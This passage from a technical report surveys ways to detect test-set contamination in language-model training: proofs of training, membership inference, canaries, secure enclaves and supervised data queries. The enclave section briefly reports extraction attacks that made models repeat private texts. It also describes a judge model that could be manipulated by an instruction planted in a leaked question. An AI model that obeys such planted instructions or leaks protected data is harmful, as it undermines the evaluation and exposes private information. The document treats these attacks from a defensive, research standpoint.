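The system also depends on a program that runs on the developer's machines and holds the signing keys. Only obfuscation, which makes code hard to understand, stops the developer from extracting or imitating those keys. That may be enough for the academic leaderboard that Liu and Sharma have launched, but a frontier developer with skilled security engineers and a lot of money at stake would be harder to stop. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume stronger, cryptographic protection, and secure hardware could be another option.

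Finally, the records cover only what happens after the run begins. If a developer fine-tunes a model that was already trained on the test set, the records can be accurate and still not reveal the contamination. To rule this out, the evaluator would need records going back to the random initial weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could cover every update, not just a random selection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, which works in two stages. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, and the developer proves that its answers are correct. Nobody else sees the data or the weights, and even a malicious developer can't prove a false statement. With PSI in the second stage, the evaluator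 could keep its questions hidden as well.

The obstacle is cost. ZkAudit's designers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. According to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. Work on language models has so far concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, present one system for it, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare it with another, VeriLoRA:

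| System | What it proves | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training of an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

The VeriLoRA proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. At the same ratio, proving the $50 million training run in the earlier estimate would cost around $50 billion. Frontier models are also much larger, and pretraining updates all their weights. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training of such models is prohibitively expensive.

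Proofs that cover only fine-tuning are closer to practical. In Akgül and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the data with a hash tree and then proves that it fine-tuned a public model on that data with the declared settings. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. The training has to use simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Such a proof could show that a company hadn't added test questions while adapting an open model, but not what the open model had seen before.

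Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then reveals some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The commitment prevents the developer from adjusting the model after seeing the text, but the proof doesn't show what the model was trained on. The developer also sees the text, so an evaluator couldn't use held-out questions without disclosing them.

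None of these methods prevents a developer from training a clean model, proving everything about it, and then giving the evaluator access to a different one. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that a model on Chatbot Arena is the same as the one its developer sells. Zero-knowledge proofs can also tie each answer to the committed weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model takes just under 15 minutes, while one company says it can prove 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. If the company's figure holds up, proving the answers to a whole benchmark would be feasible long before proving a whole training run.

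### Why the weights can't settle the question

In general, no one can work out from the finished weights whether the developer used a particular document, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and so is the average of 4, 5 and 6. Someone who knows only the average can't tell whether 9 was in the data. Each training update similarly depends on an average over a batch, so a developer may be able to find a batch that leaves out the document but has nearly the same effect as the real one. Choi and colleagues cite researchers who used this idea to forge transcripts for small neural networks.

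In *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove with current theory whether transcript checks resist forgery. Two runs on the same data don't produce exactly the same weights, because hardware calculations vary slightly. A verifier must therefore accept small deviations, and there is no good theory of how much room this leaves for a forger. It is also unknown whether someone who has the final weights can easily find a different training path to them. Fang and colleagues expect formal guarantees to require more cryptography.

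Advance commitments avoid part of this problem, because the developer has to choose its data before it knows the final weights. A zero-knowledge proof of every update avoids more of it, because the proof uses exact arithmetic, with no deviations to tolerate, and accounts for every batch from the random initial weights to the finished model. Such a proof would be the strongest available evidence that no undeclared document went into training.

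Even if the developer proves that it trained only on the documents it declared, it could have hidden the test in them. It could have included reworded questions, answers from another model that had seen the test, or data like that in the verbatim-completion experiments, and still pass an exact PSI check.

### Dishonest evaluators

Research on proofs of training focuses mostly on cheating by the developer. Liang and colleagues, for example, assume that the auditor follows the procedure and reports the result correctly. But an evaluator might favour one of the developer's rivals or depend on the developer for money.

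A hostile evaluator could invent a high overlap figure, or produce real matches by entering common web pages and calling them test questions. It could also rewrite the test after the check so that the developer can't disprove the accusation. A friendly evaluator could hide contamination by entering questions altered just enough to prevent any match.

The evaluator can answer these suspicions by committing to its questions, its answers and the rules for processing the text. It would build a hash tree like the developer's and publish the root before the check, ideally before the developer starts training. An evaluator that commits after training starts could have copied its questions from text already in the corpus. The positive controls should have a separate tree, so that the evaluator can't count them as leaked questions.

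Both commitments make it possible to settle a dispute without revealing the whole test or the whole corpus. Suppose the evaluator reports that 150 of its 500 questions leaked, and the developer denies it:

1. The evaluator gives an arbitrator the list of the 150 questions, and the arbitrator picks ten at random.
2. The evaluator reveals those ten and uses its hash tree to prove that they were part of the committed test.
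3. The developer searches its corpus for them under the arbitrator's supervision.
4. For each question it finds, the developer shows the arbitrator the document and proves that it was in the committed corpus.

If the evaluator had made up half of its matches, the chance that all ten would be real is about 0.1%. The evaluator has to retire the ten questions afterwards, a small loss for a test that has already lost 150. Step 3 needs supervision because a developer could otherwise claim to have found nothing.

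This procedure works well against false accusations of contamination but not against false findings that there is none. If the evaluator reports no leaks, there are no matches to examine. The arbitrator could have both sides repeat the check with the committed questions, but if the developer left the contaminated documents out of its commitment, the repeat would also find no matches.

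## Can contamination be found by testing the finished model instead?

Training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting it, so an evaluator can check the finished model for signs that it was trained on the test questions. These tests don't need the training corpus, so a developer can't affect their results by leaving documents out of a PSI check. They could replace the PSI check or help verify the data the developer enters into it.

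Most contamination tests on finished models use log-probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear in it. The better the model predicted the text, the higher this sum is.

### The ordering test

A benchmark file lists its questions in a certain order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find it no more likely than any other order, but a model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the model is independent of the benchmark. The evaluator tests it as follows:

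1. It joins the questions in their original order and gets the log-probability of the resulting text from the model.
2. It shuffles the questions $m$ times and gets the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. It counts the shuffled versions that the model finds more likely than the original. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the original order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 shuffles, it has one chance in 100 of coming first. An evaluator that reports contamination only when $p$ is 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly flag a clean model at most 1% of the time. This limit holds for any model and any training data.

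Very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the questions into about 50 groups, compare each group's original order with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the original orders do better overall. This version needs far fewer shuffles, but its guarantee is only approximate.

They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The faster version detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three sets that appeared once. In another experiment, detection began to work at around four copies. Missing a single copy may matter little, since a few copies hardly raised scores in the experiments with the MATH test set.

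The test assumes that the order of the questions is arbitrary. Numbered questions or adjacent duplicates would invalidate its guarantee, and Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 subject files in the MMLU benchmark for reasons like these. An evaluator can avoid the problem by shuffling its questions before first using them.

If the questions in a held-out set leaked one at a time, through a contractor or the logs of earlier tests, the corpus may not contain them in the evaluator's order. The model could then have memorized every question without showing any preference for that order.

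### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether an individual text was in the training data. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. But models also predict simple or repetitive texts well without having seen them, so other methods adjust for this. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The zlib ratio compares the model's loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression. Other methods compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same text, or with the first model's loss on slightly altered copies.

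Researchers usually rate these methods by AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

Some early results were misleading. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined a benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's training with articles written afterwards. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7, but this fell to about 0.5 when both groups of articles came from the same period. When the researchers replaced the training articles with old ones that the model had never seen, the AUC was 0.7 again, which showed that the method had detected the articles' age. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that programs that never query the model can do far better than published methods on flawed benchmarks like this.

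*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed most such differences. It compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, using training texts and unseen texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and dates. The best methods, which included the zlib ratio, one of the simplest, had an average AUC of 0.68. The zlib ratio averaged 0.59 on pretraining data but 0.78 on data from the next stage of training, mainly because curated mathematics problems are much easier to detect. This is encouraging for evaluators, since many benchmarks consist of similar problems. But when Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

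Access to the model's weights may help. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify which code files were in a model's training data. The winning entry, one of two, used signals from inside the model and gave extra weight to comments and unusual names. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that the competitors had not seen in advance. The other entry and three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

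The way the organisers chose the files could have inflated the winner's figures. To remove differences in vocabulary, they kept only files that a word-counting program had misclassified. Reversing that program's answers would classify all of them correctly, and a method trained on labelled examples might learn to do the same.

Even an AUC of 0.77 is too low for judging individual questions. If the scores of leaked and clean questions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean questions finds only about 10% of leaked ones. On a 500-question benchmark with 50 leaked questions, it would flag about five leaked questions and four or five clean ones.

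### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. The evaluator needs a suspect set, which may have leaked, and a reference set of similar texts that the developer can't have seen. In the method by Maini and colleagues, the evaluator splits both sets in half and uses the first halves to learn which combination of membership scores best separates suspect texts from reference texts. The evaluator then applies that combination to the second halves and tests whether the suspect and reference texts differ in average score.

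Maini and colleagues tested this method on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. It distinguished training text from unseen text in every part of the Pile they tested, with no false positives, though they used a lenient threshold of $p<0.1$. The method needed about 1,000 texts.

The reference set is usually the weak point, but an evaluator with a held-out set can create a good one. It could write 2,000 questions, randomly choose 1,000 for testing and keep the rest in reserve. Because the choice is random, the two groups differ only by chance. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups detects only leaks that happen after the split. If a contractor has sold all 2,000 questions to the developer, both scores will rise equally.

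Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions such a test needs:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of questions that leaked, and $e$ is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, in standard deviations. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the leak with a 5% false-positive rate, if the evaluator knows the average for clean questions precisely. With a reserve of the same size as the test, the number doubles. The following table uses the two average AUCs for the zlib ratio and assumes bell-curve scores:

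| Share leaked | Questions needed at AUC 0.78 | Questions needed at AUC 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 120 |
| 30% | 115 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1.2 million |

The smallest numbers are only rough, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests. As the table shows, the main limitation for larger tests is that they miss small leaks. At best, the smallest leak a 1,000-question test could reveal is about 10% of its questions, whereas an honest PSI check would find a single exact copy.

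### How often the verdicts are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki and colleagues, 2026) tested three detection methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its 335 evaluations checked whether a method could determine if a model's training data included a particular dataset, or one part of it such as the training questions. Only 201 results (60%) were correct, and the rest were wrong or inconclusive.

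Dataset inference often failed because its reference set did not match the questions being checked. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP. When each benchmark's test questions served as the reference set, dataset inference indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on the training questions of all three benchmarks. This probably happened because the training and test questions differ in style or difficulty. Reserving a random subset of each benchmark's questions as the reference set would avoid this problem.

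A variant called Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write the reference texts. It had the most correct results on OLMo 2, 13 out of 18, but only because it almost always reported that the model had not been trained on the data. It missed the GSM8K training questions for two of the three models. Benchmarks contain too little text to teach a language model to write convincing imitations, so the method mostly distinguishes real text from artificial text. In another experiment, generating the reference texts with a model trained on far more data raised its correct results from 12 to 23 out of 32.

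The remaining method, CoDeC, gives each dataset a contamination score. It can distinguish large pretraining sources from benchmarks, but it gives nearly the same score to the training and test questions of the same benchmark. An evaluator needs to tell these two sets of questions apart, because developers may legitimately train on the published training questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace transparent records of the training data.

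A negative result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows the test could have found a leak. Shihab and colleagues point out that training on a question may leave no trace in the outputs an evaluator can see. They recommend first trying the test on questions the model is known to have seen, and publishing the test's detection rate with the result. A determined developer can also defeat such tests.

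Shihab and colleagues further trained a small model on 200 questions from a reading test, with four copies of each. Exact copies had the strongest effect, but paraphrases also had some. Testing the finished model might therefore detect reworded questions that an exact PSI check misses.

### Why membership inference falls short of proof

An accusation of contamination is convincing only if the accuser can show that the test rarely flags clean models. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can't meet this standard for commercial models. To measure its false-positive rate, someone would have to train the same model repeatedly without the text in question and count how often the test still flagged the model. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, and they couldn't afford the training runs even if they did.

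Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, but each kind of text has problems. Texts written after the model's training differ from earlier ones in topic and style. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source months earlier, in which case neither group would be in the corpus. Authors could use their own unpublished drafts, but publishing the final version changes what other people write.

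The paper illustrates this last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many articles about Harry Potter. This would look like evidence that the model was trained on the book, even though it wasn't.

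Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Random canaries.** The owner adds a meaningless string, chosen at random from a list, before releasing the text. If the model finds that string more likely than the other 999 on a list of 1,000, the chance of a false positive is one in 1,000.
- **Watermarks.** The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout the text, then tests whether the model has picked up the same preference.
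- **Verbatim extraction.** A short prompt makes the model produce a long passage that it could hardly have guessed.

OpenAI's finding that Gemini 3 Flash could recite a SWE-bench fix from a task identifier is close to the last of these, although a model can also recite a text after seeing only near-copies or fragments of it.

A randomly chosen reserve of questions works for the same reason as canaries, because chance decides which questions the developer could have seen. The Harry Potter problem also rarely arises, since people don't write articles about confidential questions. An evaluator can therefore calculate the test's false-positive rate, which published authors usually can't do for their books.

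### Signals built into the benchmark

Evaluators can also design a benchmark so that contamination shows in the answers. *CapBencher*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, limits the score that an uncontaminated model can reach. Each question has several correct answers, but the answer key contains only one, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for a square root of 49, with only −7 in the key.

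If every question has two such answers, even a perfect model will match the key only about half the time. On a test of 500 questions, it would score above 55% only about 1% of the time. A higher score suggests that the model was trained on the key or that its developer tuned it to the test. According to the paper, the modified test still ranks models in the same order.

This method works best for strong models. A model that can solve 40% of the questions would normally score 20%, so it would have to memorise about 44% of the answer key to exceed 55%. The method also can't detect a leak of the questions alone, which happens when an evaluator sends them without the answers through a developer's interface.

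*DyePack* (2025) plants test items with preselected answers that a model would otherwise rarely give. In one demonstration, these items made up a tenth of a test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the preselected answers to 9.2% of them before fine-tuning on the test set and 97.5% after a single pass over it. The full method chooses the answers at random, so the evaluator can calculate the false-positive rate beforehand.

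Watermarks can be almost as easy to add. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rewrote benchmark questions to favor certain words, and the tested models scored about the same on the new versions. All these methods have to be set up before the first leak, so they can't help with questions that are already in use.

### What the developer sees during the test

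Like any benchmark run, most of these tests reveal the questions to the developer if the evaluator uses the developer's interface. They also reveal the answers if the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to them. In the ordering test, the evaluator sends the whole set in its original order. Dataset inference also uses up the reserved questions, because the developer has then seen them. If the developer trains its next model on the logs of these tests, that model will be contaminated.

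The evaluator can avoid disclosing questions to the developer of an open model by downloading the weights and running the test on its own computers. For a closed model, it could test with a sample of questions and then retire them. But with 100 questions and a reserve of 100, it would probably miss a leak of less than about a third of the test, even at an AUC of 0.78.

Canaries reveal less because the evaluator can send the list of random strings without any questions, though the model may recognise the right string less reliably without the surrounding text. Canary tests also need log-probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, which an interface may not provide. In that case, Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted arbiter could get access to the model's loss and run the test.

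### When PSI and a model test disagree

A PSI check shows whether certain text is in the corpus that the developer entered. A model test looks for the effects of that text on the model that the evaluator queried. The two can disagree even if both work correctly:

| PSI check | Model test | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Trace | The model learned from leaked questions |
| Match | No trace | There were too few copies to matter, the match was a stock phrase, or the model test was too weak |
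| No match | Trace | The developer left documents out, the corpus contains reworded questions, the model learned from another model's output, or the trace is a false positive |
| No match | No trace | The model is clean, or both methods missed the leak |

A trace without a match gives the evaluator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the developer cheated. The evaluator could repeat the PSI check with paraphrases of its questions, or ask for records made during training, such as those from training witnesses.

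If PSI reveals which questions matched, the evaluator can also combine the two methods. It runs PSI on both the test questions and the reserve, which keeps them hidden from the developer, and removes every question that matches. It then runs dataset inference on the rest. If the remaining test questions still score differently from the reserve, the exact copies that PSI found can't fully explain the difference.

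## Would secure hardware or supervised access to the data do the job better?

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. It can act as the intermediary that PSI is designed to avoid. Both sides send in their data, an agreed program compares the two datasets, and only the result comes out. Alternatively, the developer can keep its corpus on its own machines and run the evaluator's queries there under supervision. Organisations have tried both methods on AI models or training data, but none of the trials described below looked for leaked test questions.

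### How an enclave shows what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspected the memory would find only encrypted data.

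The signing key is also used for attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

where $sk$ is the private key and the nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. Without the nonce, the operator could replay an old attestation from a time when the enclave was running the right program.

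For a contamination check, the evaluator and the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Both read the source code of the comparison program, build it themselves and note its hash.
2. Each sends the enclave a new nonce, then checks the signature and the hash in the reply.
3. If everything matches, each sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The program compares the data, releases the result, deletes everything else and shuts down.

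The first step works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise, the parties know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. The hash also has to cover the operating system and everything else in the enclave. If the system allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the parties had checked it.

### Whom the parties must still trust

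Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a fake chip. The manufacturer also writes the chip's lowest layers of software, and nobody else can rebuild them because they are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the company hosting the machine would have to collude to read the data. They add that the closed layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target a single customer.

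Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues acknowledge in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that attackers have also broken earlier enclaves by inducing faults in the chip or measuring side effects of its work. It would therefore be better for a neutral company to host the machine.

If an enclave fails, an attacker may get both the questions and the corpus in plain text. With PSI, each side's plain text stays on its own computers.

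### Running the overlap check in an enclave

The comparison can run inside an enclave as an ordinary program like the one in the Stanford protocol. The program only has to keep the evaluator's 188,000 n-grams in memory, so it can read the corpus in small portions.

At the prices assumed earlier, scanning a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost about $21. Moving its 65 terabytes of text to a neutral host would cost another $3,250 and take about 14 hours at 10 gigabits per second. The enclave itself adds little overhead; Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which enclaves slowed AI models by less than 7%. The total is well below the roughly $20,000 estimated for Diffie-Hellman PSI, but a frontier developer could easily afford either.

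The bigger advantage is flexibility. The program can calculate each question's token overlap, ignore stock phrases that are common in the corpus, and recalculate the model's score with the leaked questions excluded. It can release only a total or the result of a threshold test, and add noise before anyone sees the figure. With PSI, several of these options need slower protocols that are hard to protect against cheating.

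A result from an enclave reveals as much as the same result from a PSI check, so the parties would still need to limit the number of runs. But an enclave makes it easier to stop an evaluator from searching for novels or medical records, because the program could examine the evaluator's entries and reject any that are not test questions.

### Matching by meaning

An enclave can also run a language model to check whether a test question and a training passage are versions of the same problem. This could find paraphrases and translations that exact PSI misses, without the restrictions that make fuzzy PSI unsuitable for text.

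Duddu and He built a system of this kind, which they call a trusted model environment. In one experiment, each party had a small set of Wikipedia abstracts, and a model had to identify which of 14 possible categories appeared in every party's set. The sets did not have to share any abstracts, so ordinary PSI might have found no matches.

They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the named categories that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct categories that the model named). If there are three correct categories and a model names two of them plus one wrong one, its F1 is 0.67.

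The models could also be tricked into repeating the private texts. Duddu and He therefore trained them to resist such requests and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. The table shows the results with and without these protections:

| Model | F1 without | F1 with | Successful attacks without | Successful attacks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
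| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

These F1 scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find leaked questions, because sorting abstracts into broad categories is a different task from recognising a reworded problem. The sets were also tiny, and the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack results are more relevant because they show that an enclave does not protect data that the program inside it reveals. A contamination check could avoid most of this risk by accepting only a yes or no from the model for each pair of texts and releasing only the total.

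An observer could estimate how many categories the sets share from how long the model takes to answer, because longer answers take longer to write. To prevent this, Duddu and He make the model produce the same number of tokens every time. A contamination check could similarly have its model judge a fixed number of passages for each question.

Having a language model compare every question with every passage would be far too slow, so the program could first use an embedding model to select the most similar passages, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. An embedding model with 100 million parameters would need about 2,100 GPU-hours, or $4,200, to process the whole corpus at the speed assumed earlier for training. Small models often use GPUs less efficiently, so the real cost could be several times higher.

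If the language model then read 100 passages for each of 1,000 questions, it would make 100,000 judgments. Duddu and He's checking model took 8.6 seconds per answer on one GPU. At that speed, the judgments would take about 240 GPU-hours and cost $480.

A dishonest developer might try to manipulate the judge, for example by adding a sentence to a leaked question that tells the model to answer no. The parties could test the judge against such tricks beforehand, but they couldn't be sure they had thought of them all. An exact comparison of n-grams isn't vulnerable to these tricks.

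### Testing a model without revealing the questions

In AI evaluation, enclaves have so far mostly served to prevent new leaks of test questions, not to detect earlier ones. The evaluator's questions and the developer's model go into the enclave, and the model answers there, so the developer never sees the questions.

TRUCE, the system built by Rajore and colleagues, offers five ways to run a private benchmark. Three of them require someone to trust another organisation:

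- The evaluator sends its questions to the developer's interface and trusts the developer not to train on them.
- The evaluator runs an open model on its own computers, and everyone else trusts it to report the results correctly.
- Both sides give their data to a third party.

The other two use an enclave or EzPC, a cryptographic system in which the two sides' computers calculate the model's answers together without revealing the model's weights or the questions. Rajore and colleagues compared these with a third party using the same type of GPU, an Nvidia H100:

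| Model | Test items | Third party, per item | Enclave, per item | Cryptography, per item | Data sent with cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,153 | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12.3 s | 199 TB |
| VGG16 (images) | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.3 s | 3.2 TB |

For Llama 2, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, whereas cryptography made it about 230 times as long. The whole test would take less than five minutes in an enclave and almost 18 hours with cryptography. The cryptographic version also assumes that both sides follow the protocol and know the model's architecture. The running times are averages over ten items, and the items for the language models were only 100 tokens long. Current models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so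 testing one with cryptography would take much longer.

#### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

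The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither could fully see. Each side provided mock data in the same format as its real data, so that a researcher could write and test the evaluation code. Both sides reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it. This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which transferring the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

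The researcher could see the model's full architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for a secret model.

#### The 2026 double-blind evaluation

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions.

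The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organisation, encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then assessed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

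The AILuminate evaluation ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the trial.

Google's inference code, the software that runs the model, is also secret, so AVERI could not read everything in the enclave. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

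Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial fell short of this plan in three ways:

- Gemini used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version in the enclave, because the build process uses private signing keys.
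- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine and verified the attestation. The argument that a host and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to expose the questions is much weaker when the host is also the company that shouldn't see them. The trial shows the method can work with a proprietary model, but an evaluator that distrusts the developer should insist on a different host and run its own check of the attestation.

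An overlap check would avoid one of these problems because it doesn't need the developer's inference code. The comparison program could be public, so both sides could read all of it.

#### Looking for old leaks

In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave could also run the statistical tests described in the previous section to look for traces of old leaks. The evaluator could compare the model's log-probabilities on 1,000 test questions and 1,000 reserve questions without revealing either set, and could then reuse the reserve questions for the next model.

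The enclave can also record which model it tested. Duddu and He's system hashes a model's weights once and includes the hash in its attestations. Hashing takes about a minute for a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the developer later ran its public service in an enclave too, customers could check that they were using the model that was tested.

### Supervised queries

OpenMined also tried a method that leaves the training data with the developer. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project with the AI research group EleutherAI in which an outside evaluator searched a private training set of more than 200,000 documents that EleutherAI hosted. The training set combined part of a web crawl, part of an instruction dataset, and a private collection from the UK AI Safety Institute that contained many documents about certain biological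 agents.

The evaluator wrote a search program using mock data and sent it to EleutherAI, which reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and inspected the results. EleutherAI then released a summary, but not the documents themselves. The program looked for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It ranked documents by how often they contained the search term, giving more weight to rare terms:

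| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because the name has few variants. Only about one in nine documents returned for "RSV" was relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones.

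OpenMined could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator looking for leaked questions doesn't know which documents contain them, so it can't tell how many its program missed. OpenMined recommends testing the program beforehand. For a contamination check, the evaluator could do this by hiding reworded questions in a public corpus and counting how many the program finds.

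Supervised access protects the developer's data well, since the developer approves both the code and the result. It doesn't protect the evaluator's questions, because the program needs them to search the data. Hashing the questions first would not help much, as the developer could test guesses against the hashes.

The evaluator also can't tell whether the developer ran the approved program on the promised data. OpenMined left this problem for future work. Running the query in an enclave would show which program ran and keep the questions hidden, but then the method becomes the enclave check described above.

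### Comparison with PSI

No method can find documents that the developer has left out of the data it provides. The methods differ in how easily the evaluator can tie that data to a corpus the developer committed to earlier:

| | PSI | Overlap check in an enclave | Supervised queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the parties must trust | The cryptography | The chip manufacturer, the host and the program | The developer, for the result and for secrecy |
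| Cost for 15 trillion tokens | About $20,000 | About $3,300, or $8,000 with matching by meaning | About $21, plus staff time |
| What it can find | Mostly exact copies | Any kind of match | Any match the developer lets the evaluator look for |
| Does the developer see the questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the evaluator check the data against a commitment? | Only with an expensive proof or spot checks | Yes, cheaply | Only with the developer's cooperation |

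Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can compare a benchmark with an earlier commitment directly, whereas a cryptographic protocol needs a zero-knowledge proof. The same is true of a corpus, because the program in the enclave can rebuild the developer's hash tree as it reads the documents and report a result only if the root matches the published one. This check would add about 18 core-hours, which would cost less than a dollar.

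This would stop a developer from committing to one corpus and entering another, but the developer could still train on documents it left out of the commitment.

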